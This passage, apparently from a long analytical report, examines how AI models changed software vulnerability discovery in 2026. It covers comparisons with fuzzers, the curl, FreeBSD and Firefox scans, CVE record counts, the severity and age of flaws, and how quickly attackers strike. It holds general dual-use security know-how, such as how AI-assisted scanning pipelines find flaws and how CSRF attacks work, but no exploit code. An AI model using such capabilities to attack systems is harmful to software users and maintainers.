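An expert therefore still helped the best agent, which had earned 86 percent of the final score alone. Some of the help required expertise, such as recognising that the agent was stuck on the wrong problem, but some required only better access, such as fetching the blocked file. The developers also knew which challenges to revisit, which the other teams did not.

Nearly all the participants were students, so the study can't show how much a top professional would add. Its models also date from 2025 or earlier. AISI's tests showed that later models are much better at long tasks, so they would probably get stuck less often. The contest was easier than real research in one important way, because players knew that every challenge contained a flaw and a correct flag proved they had found it.

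### What can a beginner find in real software?

*I've never hunted for a software vulnerability before* (Otto, 2026) describes how, in November 2026, a reporter for the cybersecurity news site CyberScoop who had no coding experience used two free AI models to find a vulnerability in six hours. The flaw was in WPIDE, a file manager and code editor plugin that more than 40,000 WordPress sites use. An outside reviewer confirmed the flaw within 24 hours, and it received a CVE number.

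It was a cross-site request forgery, in which an attacker tricks a logged-in user's browser into sending a request the user didn't intend. If the user is a site administrator, the attacker may be able to change the site. WordPress developers can guard against this with a nonce, a token that helps check that a request came from the right page.

Google's Gemini Flash 3.8 made several of the choices that an expert would normally make. Otto wanted software that was widely used but less heavily studied than a major operating system. The model suggested plugins because most WordPress vulnerabilities are in them, and then suggested those that handle files. It then told Otto to open the plugin's code and search for a label that marks functions a browser can call. Otto did not know what the label meant and treated the instructions "like directions on a map".

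A free chatbot thus supplied much of the judgement that is scarce according to the multiplier account. But Otto was not a typical beginner, because a journalist who covers the security industry knows that vulnerabilities have types, that some targets matter more than others, and where to send a report. Otto also described only one success, which does not show how many other beginners spend six hours and find nothing.

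The WordPress cases suggest that AI may help both beginners and experts without making them equally capable. Kues, a professional, reported a flaw in WordPress itself that let attackers run commands. Otto, a beginner, found a flaw in one plugin that an attacker could exploit only by tricking a logged-in user. Two cases involving different models can't establish a pattern, but they show why counting vulnerabilities can make beginners look closer to experts than they are.

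The Anthropic engineers who woke up to a working exploit had no security training, but they achieved something technically harder than Otto did. They had general technical skill and a strong model that few outsiders could get. Their result suggests that this combination can replace security training in at least some cases. Otto's suggests that, for an easier kind of flaw, a weaker model can be enough even without technical training.

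Public records provide evidence on a larger scale. In Lbath and colleagues' count, first-time finders received 70 percent of the credits for finding vulnerabilities in 2026. If AI had mainly increased the output of established researchers, they would probably have received a larger share. This suggests that AI helps newcomers.

But it does not show that these newcomers were unskilled or that they used AI. A first-time finder may be an experienced programmer who has started looking for security flaws, or a professional whose earlier work went uncredited. The share of first-time finders in earlier years is also needed for comparison, because many people may always have found one vulnerability and then stopped. The multiplier account predicts that established researchers will find most of the serious flaws, but a count of all credits does not test this because it gives minor and critical flaws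 the same weight.

### The cost of unchecked reports

AI tools also let beginners send convincing reports about flaws that do not exist. Curl's maintainers received many of these in 2025, a year in which they confirmed few of the reports they were sent. For each person like Otto who can tell whether the model is right, a project may hear from many who cannot.

A later AI scan of curl was more successful, and Stenberg and the other maintainers found real bugs behind most of its reports. The tools had changed by then, so it is impossible to say how much of the improvement came from better models and how much from more careful use. But the contrast suggests that using AI did not have to produce so many bad reports in 2025.

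The bad reports support, in one respect, the view that AI multiplies skill. A beginner with AI can produce far more reports than before and so appear more productive, but if the beginner cannot check them, a skilled maintainer has to do that extra work.

Experts have less of an advantage in checking reported flaws when software can do the checking, as it can with memory errors. Their advantage should last longer for flaws that depend on what the developers intended.

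Bug bounty platforms have started to prioritize reports by who sent them. Sprague wrote that in 2026 HackerOne began giving priority to researchers with a record of valid, reproducible reports that nobody else had already filed. Sprague acknowledged that this is fair only if talented newcomers can build a record quickly. Until they do, a beginner may find a serious flaw as fast as an expert and still wait longer for someone to read the report.

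## Does AI find flaws that other methods miss?

A flaw can stay hidden for years because nobody searched that code, because a search happened to miss it, or because the search method could not detect it. In the first two cases, more fuzzing or more staff might also have found the flaw, so AI's advantage is finding it sooner or more cheaply. AI adds a new ability to detect flaws only in the third case.

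Google has compared AI and fuzzing on Chrome's V8. Its fuzzer Fuzzilli, which generates JavaScript programs to provoke failures, usually starts testing a new change within a few hours, while the AI system, Big Sleep, runs its review once a day. Both report through ClusterFuzz, so Groß could count their results for April to September 2026 in the same bug tracker.

### How 441 reports became 45 vulnerabilities

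| What is counted | Big Sleep | Fuzzilli |
|---|---|---|
| All reports | 441 | 316 |
| Reports classed as vulnerabilities | 95 | 178 |
| Those that led to a fix, without duplicates or intended behaviour | 45 | 37 |

The lead changes hands twice. Without Big Sleep's many reports of configuration problems, Fuzzilli is ahead by almost two to one.

But many of Fuzzilli's reports were probably repeats. ClusterFuzz recognises a duplicate by its crash signature, which it derives from the functions that were running when the program failed, but one flaw can produce slightly different signatures. In May, for example, ClusterFuzz filed a Fuzzilli report, assigned it to an engineer and closed it later the same day because the input no longer caused a crash. A fix for another report had most likely repaired the same flaw. To exclude such cases, Groß counted only reports mentioned in at least one fix.

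Chance could easily explain the final gap of 45 to 37. The comparison also doesn't show which method is cheaper, because Google's engineers had put some work into making ClusterFuzz efficient but not Big Sleep, and they hadn't tuned either system to find bugs at the lowest cost.

### Why the overlap is both 25 and 60 percent

In the bug tracker, 25 percent of the specific bugs overlapped between Fuzzilli and Big Sleep. Groß warns that this method tends to underestimate the overlap. One likely reason is that once one tool reports a flaw and engineers fix it, the other can't report it, even if it would have found it. Different crash signatures could also hide a match.

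Project Zero therefore ran separate experiments on vulnerabilities reported since 2023 and estimated that the overlap between what the two tools are able to find is roughly 60 percent. The lower figure describes the overlap in daily use.

If overlap means the share of all distinct flaws that both tools found, we can apply each figure to the 45 and 37 fixed vulnerabilities as a rough illustration.

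| Found by | At 25% overlap | At 60% overlap |
|---|---|---|
| Both tools | 16 | 31 |
| Only Big Sleep | 29 | 14 |
| Only Fuzzilli | 21 | 6 |

Under either figure, Google would miss some vulnerabilities if it stopped using the fuzzer, and more if it stopped using the AI. Groß recommends that software makers use both.

But a partial overlap does not prove that the tools detect different kinds of flaw. If someone runs one tool twice, and each run independently has a chance p of finding any given flaw, both runs find it with probability p² and at least one does with probability 2p − p². The expected overlap, meaning the share of found flaws that both runs find, is then p/(2 − p). That is 25 percent if p is 40 percent and 60 percent if p is 75 percent, so two runs of the same tool could produce either of Project Zero's figures.

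AI models' findings overlap even less with one another. *AI vulnerability models find almost no common flaws* (Mitchell, 2026) describes an experiment in which the security company Echo gave three models the same scaffold and the same code from three widely used open-source projects. The models were Claude Mythos 5.1, OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol and the open-weight GLM-5.3. They produced 446 findings, which Echo cut to 121 distinct potential issues by removing repeats, false alarms and flaws that an attacker could not reach. Only one of the 121 was found by all three models, 20 were found by two, and 100 were found by just one.

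This disagreement may come partly from luck and partly from real differences between the models. Running each model several times would help to separate the two. Either way, because the three searches barely overlapped, they probably missed many more flaws. The result also weakens the argument from HackerOne's chief executive that everyone who searches with the same few models misses the same flaws, since even a few models can differ a great deal in what they find.

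### Flaws that cause no crash

There is stronger evidence that AI can find flaws that fuzzers can't recognise. Anthropic's *Finding logic bugs without general-purpose bug oracles* (2026) covers logic bugs, where a program breaks one of its own unwritten rules without crashing.

*Anthropic's AI bug tests uncover previously undisclosed flaws* (Pogorelec, 2026) reports the results of a test on 21 such bugs, disclosed between 2016 and 2026, from four open-source projects, including SQLite. The researchers gave Claude Mythos 5 the code from before each repair and tried four search methods, three times per bug. They counted a bug as found if one of the model's inputs produced different results in the repaired and unrepaired versions. In half of the trials, they also told the model which rule the program should obey.

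| Method | Found without the rule | Found with the rule |
|---|---|---|
| An agent reviews the code | 11 | 20 |
| The model tries to prove the code correct, in informal terms | 8 | 21 |
| Symbolic execution, which works out what inputs lead where in the code | 0 | 2 confirmed, of 13 the model noticed while reading |
| Fuzzing with the model's help | 0 | 1 |

Fuzzing found almost nothing even with the rule, presumably because a fuzzer still has to happen to generate an input that breaks it. Reading the code worked much better, and the rule nearly doubled the number of bugs that code review found. A developer who knows what the program is supposed to do can therefore still add a lot, which supports the multiplier account for this kind of flaw.

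All 21 bugs were already known, so the test compares AI with other automated methods, not with people. The model's training data might also have included descriptions of some of them. That problem doesn't apply to the previously undisclosed bugs the team found in macOS, the Rust compiler, Caliptra (a security component for computer chips), and the part of Linux that checks small programs before they run inside the kernel.

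AI can also make formal verification affordable. This thorough method, which mathematically proves that a program has a certain property, used to take experts years. Anthropic's *LLMs are making formal software verification feasible at a much larger scale* (2026) describes how Claude proved security properties of 123 open-source libraries and, in the process, found bugs that had gone unnoticed for years. An expert with enough time could have found them by the same method, but few projects could have paid for the work.

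*Vulnerability Discovery and Exploitation Trends in the AI Era* (Google Threat Intelligence Group, 2026) concludes that AI is already changing the types of vulnerability people discover. Vulnerabilities found with AI are more likely to let an attacker run code remotely, according to *Google: AI Is Changing the Pace and Profile of Vulnerability Discovery* (Kovacs, 2026). That could be because AI is better at finding such flaws, or because people direct it at code that handles data from the internet, where those flaws are most common.

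### One vulnerability in curl

Mythos Preview's scan of curl reported five vulnerabilities, and the maintainers confirmed only one. Sceptics often cite this result, but curl is a hard target. It has about 176,000 lines of code, and its developers have rewritten the average line several times. They also run static analysers constantly and have fuzzed the program for years.

Stenberg (2026), in *Mythos finds a curl vulnerability*, explains that someone else with access to the model ran the scan and sent him the report. The report predicted that finding anything in curl's most heavily used code was "unlikely", and it listed no problems there and no memory errors anywhere. It listed five claimed vulnerabilities and about twenty ordinary bugs, with hardly any false alarms among the bugs. The maintainers counted three false positives among the five claimed vulnerabilities, and Epoch AI later counted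 four.

Stenberg concluded that the hype around the model "was primarily marketing". He saw no evidence that it found more, or more advanced, problems than earlier AI tools. But in the same post, he wrote that AI tools find security flaws significantly better than any traditional code analyser. They can detect when a comment contradicts the code beneath it, flag code that violates a network protocol's specification, and check code written for platforms where the project can't run its other tools.

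One reply is that earlier AI tools had already swept the code. Over the previous eight to ten months, tools from AISLE, ZeroPath and OpenAI had led to 200 to 300 bug fixes in curl, including probably a dozen or more vulnerabilities. Stenberg accepted that those tools had easier bugs to find. In *curl up 2026 summary* (2026), he noted that countless people had also pointed out in reply that curl is among the most scrutinised code in existence. Any tool will look worse searching last than it would have searching first. Both sides can accept Epoch AI's conclusion that AI models were already very good at finding vulnerabilities before Mythos Preview.

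Epoch AI also suggested that the earlier tools seemed to have found everything in curl that Mythos Preview could have. Later results show that many flaws remained. Anthropic's November scan, which produced 45 reports, added five confirmed vulnerabilities, all of low severity. Stenberg counted 81 confirmed vulnerabilities in 2026 from all sources, some of them from before the May scan. The project had published 188 in its entire history up to May. Only 14 of the 81 came from mistakes that a memory-safe programming language would probably have prevented. Most of the rest presumably don't cause memory errors, which makes them harder for a fuzzer to detect.

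Other projects got much longer lists of flaws. Firefox's developers fixed 423 security flaws in April 2026, more than in the previous 15 months combined. *Are Mythos cyber capabilities overstated*, an essay by a writer with penetration testing experience, credits Mythos Preview with finding 271 of them. In the same month, the model found 90 critical and 141 important bugs in Microsoft's SharePoint, according to internal slides described in a ProPublica investigation that Techdirt republished.

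The reverse-engineering program radare2 is a closer comparison with curl because its maintainer had already fixed everything that an earlier OpenAI sweep found. Anthropic's scanner then sent 372 reports. In *Myths in R2Land* (2026), the maintainer, who writes as pancake, reports spotting no false positives among them. Radare2 has over a million lines of code, so that is at most one report per 2,700 lines. The scanner sent curl 45 reports, or about one per 4,000 lines, so the difference in code quality is smaller than it appears from the totals. The two maintainers also set different standards, and curl had recently raised its threshold for calling a bug a vulnerability.

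### New flaws of familiar kinds

According to Epoch AI, Mozilla considered Mythos Preview as good as elite security researchers but said it had not found entirely new classes of vulnerability. Stenberg likewise had not seen any of the AI tools used on curl report a new kind of flaw, though they find more new instances of known mistakes than older tools did.

AI can still find flaws of a known class that others have missed. Buffer overflows have been familiar for decades, yet the one in FreeBSD's file-sharing code went unnoticed for 17 years. Most professional researchers never identify a new class of flaw either. The absence of new classes has a practical benefit, because measures that prevent a whole class of flaw should work whether a person or an AI is searching for it.

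### Can small models find the same flaws?

AISLE, which sells an AI system for finding and repairing vulnerabilities, argued soon after Anthropic's announcement that much cheaper models could already find what Mythos Preview found, which would mean the new model added little to discovery. In *AI Cybersecurity After Mythos*, Fort gave eight small or inexpensive models only the function that contained the FreeBSD flaw, each in a single request without tools. All eight recognised the overflow. The smallest used 3.6 billion parameters at a time, a tiny number for a 2026 model, and cost 11 cents per million tokens.

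The OpenBSD flaw, which depends on numbers wrapping around, was harder. Only one of the eight models explained all of it. Another found part of it, and a third labeled the code "robust".

Recognising a flaw in an isolated snippet is much easier than finding it in a full codebase. The tester has already picked one function from millions of lines, which suggests that something is wrong with it. The model also doesn't have to gather information from other files. Fort told the models that the FreeBSD function handled data from the network and that the sender controlled the data's length. As *Are Mythos cyber capabilities overstated* points out, the OpenBSD prompt asked the models to consider what happens when the numbers wrap around, which is a large part of the answer.

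Testing models on snippets also doesn't show how many false alarms they would raise across a whole codebase. Fort later showed six of the models the repaired FreeBSD function, three times each. They reported a vulnerability in 12 of the 18 runs, although it was no longer there. FreeBSD's kernel has about 35,000 source files, so a model that wrongly flagged files at that rate would raise more than 23,000 false alarms. Repaired code looks unusually suspicious, so the real rate should be much lower, but even 1 percent would mean 350 false alarms.

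Tests with less help gave mixed results. Semgrep, which makes code scanning software, asked several models, including Claude Opus 4.6 and GPT-5.4, to find vulnerabilities in the complete files containing the two flaws. None found either flaw, according to *Are Mythos cyber capabilities overstated*, and most attempts still failed when Semgrep pointed to the right function. But The Decoder's *The myth of Claude Mythos crumbles* reports that when the security company Vidoc tested models on the OpenBSD flaw, Opus 4.6 found it in all three runs and GPT-5.4 in none. Opus 4.6's opposite results in the two tests suggest that the scaffold and prompt matter a great deal.

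AISLE then tried searching the whole FreeBSD kernel. Fort's *System Over Model* describes a simple scanner that sends every file to a cheap model, which summarises the file and then looks for flaws. The scanner sends further requests to the same model to try to filter out false alarms. It never runs the code or chooses where to look. Fort argues that a modest model can make up for its weaker reasoning by reading everything.

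Five of six models found the known FreeBSD flaw in at least two of three runs when tested on the file containing it, this time without hints about the function. The scan of all 35,000 files took ten hours and left hundreds of candidates. AISLE reviewed the 30 to 40 highest-ranked ones with AI coding assistants and reported several real bugs, at least one of which a FreeBSD maintainer confirmed. The scans and tests cost under $100 in total.

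This is much better evidence than the snippet test, because it shows that cheap models can find some real flaws without being told where they are. But AISLE had tuned the prompts for memory errors, and Fort expected the scanner to miss many of the more complicated flaws that AISLE had found in other software. He did not report finding the OpenBSD flaw this way. AISLE also did not test whether the models could build working exploits, where Mythos Preview's lead in Epoch AI's index is clearest.

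AISLE has a commercial reason to argue that the system around a model matters more than the model. *Are Mythos cyber capabilities overstated* adds that Schneier, who cited AISLE's research when calling Mythos Preview marketing hype, apparently advises the company. However, AISLE published the scanner, so anyone can check the company's claims. Other people can also use the security knowledge in the scanner's prompts without having that knowledge themselves.

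### Better models or more spending?

The largest apparent sign of a jump in discovery comes from companies' own vulnerability counts. Epoch AI found that high and critical vulnerabilities at 21 notable organisations exceeded the 2025 baseline by 142 percent in April 2026 and by 262 percent in May. Mythos Preview came out in April, but the timing alone doesn't show that the model caused the increase.

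But at the same time, Anthropic was offering its partners up to $100 million in credits for using the model, and OpenAI had its own programme. The number of flaws found is public, but the amount spent on searching and the number found per dollar are not. If spending doubled, a 3.6-fold rise in flaws found would mean that searchers found 1.8 times as many per dollar. If spending rose tenfold, they found only about a third as many per dollar as before. Even that would not prove that the model was worse, because flaws usually become harder to find as a search continues.

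To separate the two explanations, researchers would have to give old and new models the same budget and the same unsearched code. Anthropic's test of logic bugs partly meets these conditions. The researchers gave nine models the same code review task without stating the rules. Claude Sonnet 4.5 found one of the 21 bugs, Claude Opus 4.5 found five and Claude Mythos 5.2 found 15, according to Pogorelec. The newer models did better under the same method, but the test limited only the number of runs, not the cost of each run.

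The models might rank differently if they were compared on equal budgets. In Echo's experiment, Mythos 5.1 produced the most findings that passed validation, but its search cost $303, compared with $30 for GPT-5.6 Sol and $22 for GLM-5.3, Mitchell reports. A team could run GPT-5.6 Sol ten times for the price of one Mythos 5.1 search, and nobody has yet shown which would find more.

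## Is AI behind the rise in reported vulnerabilities?

Software makers and other authorised organisations published 89,749 CVE records from January to October 2026, up from 39,638 in the same months of 2025, according to Lbath and colleagues. The monthly total nearly quadrupled during 2026, from 4,302 in January to 16,949 in October. But most records don't mention how the flaw was found, so they provide much less evidence about what caused the rise than about when it happened.

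### Several counts of the same rise

Google's analysts counted 5,045 disclosures in January 2026 and 10,740 in August, according to *AI-Found Vulnerabilities More Likely to Enable RCE, Google Says* (Mascellino, 2026). Their January count is 17 percent higher than Lbath and colleagues' count. *CVE 2026 Half-Year Forecast Update* (Gamblin, 2026) used the same public catalogue as Lbath and colleagues and reported almost the same January number, 4,283.

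Counts can differ because analysts use different dates. Gamblin used the day a record entered the catalogue, which may be long after someone disclosed the flaw. Google counts "disclosures" and may date them differently. Some analysts may also include flaws without a CVE record, or exclude records that the issuer later withdrew.

The sources' figures match more closely for the summer. Gamblin counted 20,293 records from January to April. Subtracting these and October's records from Lbath and colleagues' total leaves about 52,500 for May to September, or about 10,500 a month, which is close to Google's figures for July and August.

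| Period | CVE records per month |
|---|---|
| January to October 2025 | About 4,000 |
| January to April 2026 | About 5,100 |
| May to September 2026 | About 10,500 |
| October 2026 | 16,949 |

VulnCheck's count of CVE records for 2026 reached 100,222 on 13 November. *100.000 CVEs* (Cornelißen, 2026) reports that the tracking site CVE.ICU had 97,664 the next morning. By either count, 2026 already had twice as many records as all of 2025.

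If November and December each match October, the year will end with about 123,600 records, above the range that FIRST, an international association of security response teams, forecast in February. SecureWorld's *FIRST Forecast* (2026) gives the median forecast as 59,427 records, with a 90 percent interval from 30,012 to 117,673. Spread evenly over the year, the median would give about 19,800 records by the end of April, close to the actual number, so by that measure the year was going roughly as expected until May. Gamblin reported that the same four months were 46 percent above forecast, but used a much lower FIRST figure of 43,757.

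### Few records name an AI system

Lbath and colleagues found 268 records from 2025 that credited an AI system or its operator with the discovery, and 2,290 from the first ten months of 2026. The credit could appear in the record itself or in a list published by an AI company or software maker. These records made up between 2.4 and 2.8 percent of the total in each quarter of 2026.

That range is a minimum. Only 43 percent of the year's records name any finder, and a credited person may have used AI. For example, the security researcher Naveen Sunkavally found a flaw in Apache's ActiveMQ messaging software after giving Claude a couple of basic prompts. He described the work as "80% Claude with 20% gift-wrapping by a human" (Garrity, 2026, *The First CVE Wave*). If a record credits only the researcher, a count of AI finders could easily miss AI's role.

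*AI finds plenty of security flaws* (Joos, 2026) reports a separate count by VulnCheck, which traced 1,061 vulnerabilities from the first half of 2026 to AI-assisted discovery. That is about 180 a month. Lbath and colleagues' count averages 229 a month, but it includes the busier months that followed. Anthropic's work accounts for only a small part of the surge. Cornelißen notes that by 9 November, VulnCheck had credited the company with 442 records, about 0.5 percent of the year's total.

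Some people who handle the reports think AI's real share is far larger. Josh Bressers of VulnCheck told The Register that AI-assisted searching drives "a majority of what we're seeing". The total number of records rose by about 50,000, while the number naming an AI finder rose by about 2,000. For AI to account for half of the rise, there would have to be about eleven uncredited AI finds for every credited one. That is plausible because so many records name no finder, but the records can't confirm Bressers's judgement.

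The steady share of AI credits is harder to explain. January's total was only slightly above the 2025 average, so AI was probably not adding many records yet. If AI caused nearly all the growth since January, and people credited it as often as before, its share of the credits should have increased severalfold, but it hardly changed. Either finders became less likely to name AI, or much of the growth had other causes. The first explanation is quite possible, because companies searching their own code have little reason to credit a tool in public.

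### Who published the extra records?

From 2019 to 2025, the number of vulnerability records that software makers and projects issued for their own products grew at most 1.3-fold a year. In 2026 it grew 2.8-fold. Records from third parties, such as researchers and bug bounty programmes, had been growing faster than the owners' records since 2022, but in 2026 they grew only 1.6-fold. Lbath and colleagues point out that owners already had access to their code, so the reversal suggests that owners have gained the most from AI searches so far.

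But the organization that issues a record didn't necessarily find the flaw. When Anthropic reports a flaw in Firefox, for example, Mozilla normally issues the record. So some of the increase in records issued by software owners comes from flaws that outsiders found.

Microsoft's monthly security updates fixed an average of about 100 flaws before June, according to Cisco's threat intelligence unit, Talos. In October, the company fixed more flaws than it used to fix in a year.

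| Microsoft's update, 2026 | Flaws fixed |
|---|---|
| April | 169 |
| May | 118 |
| June | 571, including 208 of Microsoft's own |
| July | 622 |
| September | 975 |
| October | 1,415 |
| November | About 1,090 |

The figures up to July come from WeLiveSecurity's *Black Hat USA 2026*, those for September and October from Hinton's *Vulnerability Counts Doubled. Exploited Flaws Rose 37%, Talos Says* (2026), and November's from Otto's *Microsoft fixes over 1,000 vulnerabilities in November Patch Tuesday* (2026). The figures may not all be counted the same way, as the two numbers for June suggest, but different counting methods could not produce a tenfold rise.

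The Next Web reported that Microsoft credited AI discovery for the July surge. Oracle fixed 1,449 flaws that month, up from 309 a year earlier. Chrome's vulnerability records were up 563 percent by mid-May. Garrity suspected that AI tools were behind the increase but had no confirmation of which tools Google had used.

### The case for changed record-keeping

Six issuers published two thirds of the additional records: GitHub, VulnCheck, Oracle, the Linux kernel project, Chrome and Microsoft. A change in how these few organisations work could therefore make the whole catalogue grow.

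Gamblin, an engineer at Cisco, used data up to the end of April to make the strongest case that the catalogue was covering more flaws, rather than that software had become less secure. Gamblin attributed almost all the growth beyond the forecast to two organisations, GitHub and VulnCheck. GitHub published 4,313 records in the first four months of the year, up from 785 a year earlier. It had expanded its review team and was assigning CVE numbers to older advisories that had only GitHub's own identifiers. VulnCheck went from 26 records to 837 by numbering flaws that no other issuer had claimed.

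Numbering old advisories seems to explain only part of the rise, because GitHub also received far more new reports. According to Cyber Daily, people made four times as many reports through GitHub from January to March 2026 as in the previous 90 days. The number of people reporting and the number of projects they reported on both more than doubled, and nobody submitted more than about 3 percent of the reports.

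The growth also continued long after April. Gamblin expected it to level off as GitHub worked through its old advisories, and projected 5,784 records for October if publishing continued as it had. The actual number was almost three times that. By then the rise had reached every class of vulnerability and about two thirds of the largest issuers. Even if the six biggest contributors had published no more than in 2025, the total would still have risen by about 42 percent.

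The number of records was already growing before Mythos Preview. It was up 27.9 percent early in the year, according to Infosecurity Magazine's *AI Companies to Play Bigger Role in CVE Program, Says CISA*. APNIC's *Rising CVEs in the AI epoch* (2026) summarises a report that attributed the growth up to mid-year to both AI and wider cataloguing. Record-keeping probably accounts for much of the rise until April and AI for most of it since then, although nobody has measured the split.

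Counts of published records can also understate how many flaws AI finds. Mozilla published 176 records from January to April, fewer than the 271 Firefox flaws that Mythos Preview alone had found. Mozilla must have grouped many of those flaws under shared numbers or left them unnumbered. A company that publishes one record for ten related bugs will seem to have found fewer flaws than one that numbers each bug separately.

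Large batches also distort the totals over short periods. On 25 March, issuers published 619 records, 248 of them from one company that covers WordPress plugins. Google's researchers said a handful of vendors, including Oracle and the router software maker Totolink, accounted for many of the year's disclosures. The growth from January to October is therefore stronger evidence than a jump in any one month.

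### Are the new flaws more serious?

The share of scored records rated high or critical rose from 46 percent in 2025 to 56 percent in July to October 2026. Cataloguing minor flaws that previously went unnumbered should have lowered that share, so it can't be the only source of the extra records. If unscored records are similarly severe, October had about 9,500 high or critical flaws, compared with about 1,800 in an average month of 2025.

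The mix of issuers can affect this share because some publish more serious flaws than others, so Lbath and colleagues recalculated it using the 2025 mix for every period. The share was 38 percent in 2023, 42 percent in 2024, 46 percent in 2025 and 57 percent in the latest months. It rose by about four points a year before the surge, and then by eleven.

Flaws in records naming an AI finder were about as likely to be severe as those in other records from the same issuers. So the increase in severity does not show that AI is especially good at finding severe flaws. But people may have used AI to find many of the flaws in the other records too, which would make the comparison less informative.

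Google's analysts found a larger difference. Half of the flaws that they considered likely to be AI discoveries allowed remote code execution. Among other CVE records, the share was 26 percent. The analysts also rated the risk of each flaw on their own scale, as Mascellino reports:

| Google's risk rating, January to August 2026 | Likely found by AI | Other flaws |
|---|---|---|
| Low | 39% | 69% |
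| Medium | 58% | 28% |
| High (the remainder) | About 3% | About 3% |

AI discoveries were twice as likely to be medium risk, but no more likely to be high risk. Google reserves its high rating for flaws that attackers could exploit reliably and on a wide scale, with no major obstacle. High-risk disclosures still rose from 131 in January to 350 in August, slightly faster than total disclosures, according to Woollacott (2026) in *Vulnerability disclosures are rocketing, but AI is changing the types of flaw*.

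The choice of target may explain why Google found a difference in severity but Lbath and colleagues did not. Google compared AI discoveries with everything else in the catalogue, including many flaws in small plugins, whereas Lbath and colleagues compared them with flaws from the same issuers, which often affect similar software. Google attributed much of the difference it found to researchers pointing their agents at critical infrastructure instead of scanning widely.

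### Old flaws are surfacing

The age of the flaws is better evidence of the cause. If programmers had started writing worse software, most of the extra flaws would be new. Lbath and colleagues measured each flaw's age from the release that introduced it to the fix. From July to October 2026, issuers reported 6 to 11 times as many severe flaws per month that were at least ten years old as they did in 2025. The range covers four groups: the Linux kernel, Windows, open-source packages, and other software with dated releases.

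Most of the increase in old flaws came from the overall rise in records, but their share of records with a known age also rose by 6 to 9 percentage points. Assigning numbers to old advisories late would not make their flaws look older, because a flaw's age is measured only up to its fix.

This fits what AI systems did in tests, where they found flaws in code that experts and fuzzers had examined for years. It would also fit a large increase in searching by any effective method. The main weakness is that Lbath and colleagues could date most of the kernel's flaws, but only 2 to 3 percent of those elsewhere.

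### Will the flaws run out?

In 2014, Schneier asked in an essay for The Atlantic whether vulnerabilities are sparse or plentiful, and the security specialist Dan Geer took up the question in a conference speech that August. If a program has ten serious flaws, repairing five removes half of an attacker's options. If it has ten thousand, repairing five makes almost no difference, and the next person to search will probably find different ones. Lbath and colleagues note that forecasts of the surge ending once AI has finished searching existing code are based on the assumption that vulnerabilities are sparse.

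Two earlier studies examined whether mature software runs out of vulnerabilities. In 2005, Eric Rescorla found no clear evidence that it does. A year later, Andy Ozment and Stuart Schechter found that vulnerability discoveries in OpenBSD had declined after years of audits.

The decline in discoveries in OpenBSD shows only that people were finding fewer flaws with the methods they had. The system still contained flaws, although they had become harder to find. Mythos Preview found one from 1998 that earlier audits had missed.

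A search can seem to have found nearly all of a program's flaws when many are left. Suppose a tool can detect 1,000 flaws in a program, and each pass finds half of those that remain. The first four passes find 500, 250, 125 and about 62, so few flaws seem to be left. If a better tool can detect another 800, the count jumps to more than 400 on its first pass.

Yan Shoshitaishvili's team at Arizona State University used older GPT models to search the Linux kernel and found about 300 vulnerabilities, according to WeLiveSecurity. The team found about 600 after improving the workflow around the models, and about 1,000 after also training them on the properties of known flaws. It couldn't report the vulnerabilities as fast as it found them, so the maintainers had presumably confirmed only some of them. If the counts are roughly right, the first search missed most of the kernel's vulnerabilities.

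The overlap between searches can also give a rough estimate of how many issues remain unfound. In Echo's comparison of three models, 100 of the 121 potential issues came from only one model and 20 from two. Ecologists use similar counts to estimate how many species a survey has missed, because many species seen only once suggest many not seen at all. Applying one standard formula to Echo's figures gives (2/3) × 100² / (2 × 20), or about 167 unseen issues, for a total of roughly 290. This estimate is too high if each model specialises in different kinds of flaw, and it treats all 121 potential issues as real.

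In the public records, Lbath and colleagues found no sign that flaws were running out in the code whose age they could determine. The total number of records was still rising in October, but that is weak evidence, because more searching would raise the total even if flaws were sparse. The age data are more informative. If the old flaws were running out, their share of new reports should be falling, but it has been rising.

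New software also adds vulnerabilities. Google's analysts tracked more than 1,500 vulnerabilities disclosed in 2026 in AI-related software, over half of them in frameworks that coordinate AI agents. In WeLiveSecurity's optimistic forecast, developers will use AI to remove flaws before release, so few new ones will reach the public. For the surge to end that way, developers would have to remove flaws faster than they add them and also clear the old ones.

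### How long could the surge last?

Hinton reports that Talos expects the surge to level off once AI has worked through old code. Other practitioners argue that fixing bugs one at a time will never bring their number close to zero. The two accounts of AI's role don't settle this dispute, but they imply different limits on the pace of discovery.

| | If flaws are sparse | If flaws are plentiful |
|---|---|---|
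| Autonomy account | A steep, short surge, because agents sweep old code quickly | A surge that lasts as long as people pay for computing, with new jumps when models improve |
| Multiplier account | A lower, longer surge, because experts can examine only so much code at once | A lasting rise to a higher level, limited by the number of skilled people |

So far, the steep growth fits the autonomy account better, because the number of skilled researchers could not have quadrupled between January and October. The multiplier account can still explain the growth if each researcher became several times more productive, or if software makers moved many of their existing engineers to security work.

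A surge may take years to fade after it peaks. Lbath and colleagues sketched a scenario in which the number of discoveries credited to AI halves every 10 to 24 months after the peak. At the slower rate, a quarter of the peak level would remain after four years. They based the scenario partly on how discoveries changed after fuzzing and audits were first introduced.

The number of published records could stay high even after discoveries slow, because people have to review, report and often fix a flaw before its record appears. Joos reports that by mid-2026, Anthropic's Project Glasswing had produced more than 23,000 findings but only 126 published records. Many of the findings will never become CVE records because they are false, minor or duplicates. But even if all searching stopped, maintainers would still be publishing flaws from that backlog for some time.

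## Are attackers striking sooner?

The surge in published flaws has given attackers more to choose from, and AI can now turn some of those flaws into exploits within hours. If attackers were widely using AI this way, the time between a flaw's publication and the first attack should be shrinking. One measure of this time fell by a third in early 2026, while another has hardly changed since 2022. A third measure, which counts from the release of the patch, turned negative in 2025, so on average the first attack came before the patch.

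### What does each measurement count?

VulnCheck keeps a list of vulnerabilities for which it has evidence of attacks. It added 884 flaws in 2025 (Garrity, 2026, *State of Exploitation 2026*) and 495 in the first half of 2026 (Garrity, 2026, *State of Exploitation 1H-2026*). For each flaw, VulnCheck measures the time from the CVE record's publication to the earliest evidence of an attack. The median fell from 120 days to 80. But the share of flaws that attackers were using by publication day also fell, from 28.9 to 23.4 percent.

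Faster attackers should presumably have raised that share. But the median time to attack can fall even when the share does too, because the median depends only on the flaw in the middle of the ranking. In 2025, 29 percent of the flaws came under attack by publication day and another 21 percent within the next 120 days, bringing the total to half. In the first half of 2026, 23 percent came under attack by publication day, and it took only 80 days for another 27 percent to bring the total to half. So attacks became more concentrated in the weeks after publication. The drop in the share attacked by publication day may just be a return to normal, since Garrity put it at 23.6 percent in 2024.

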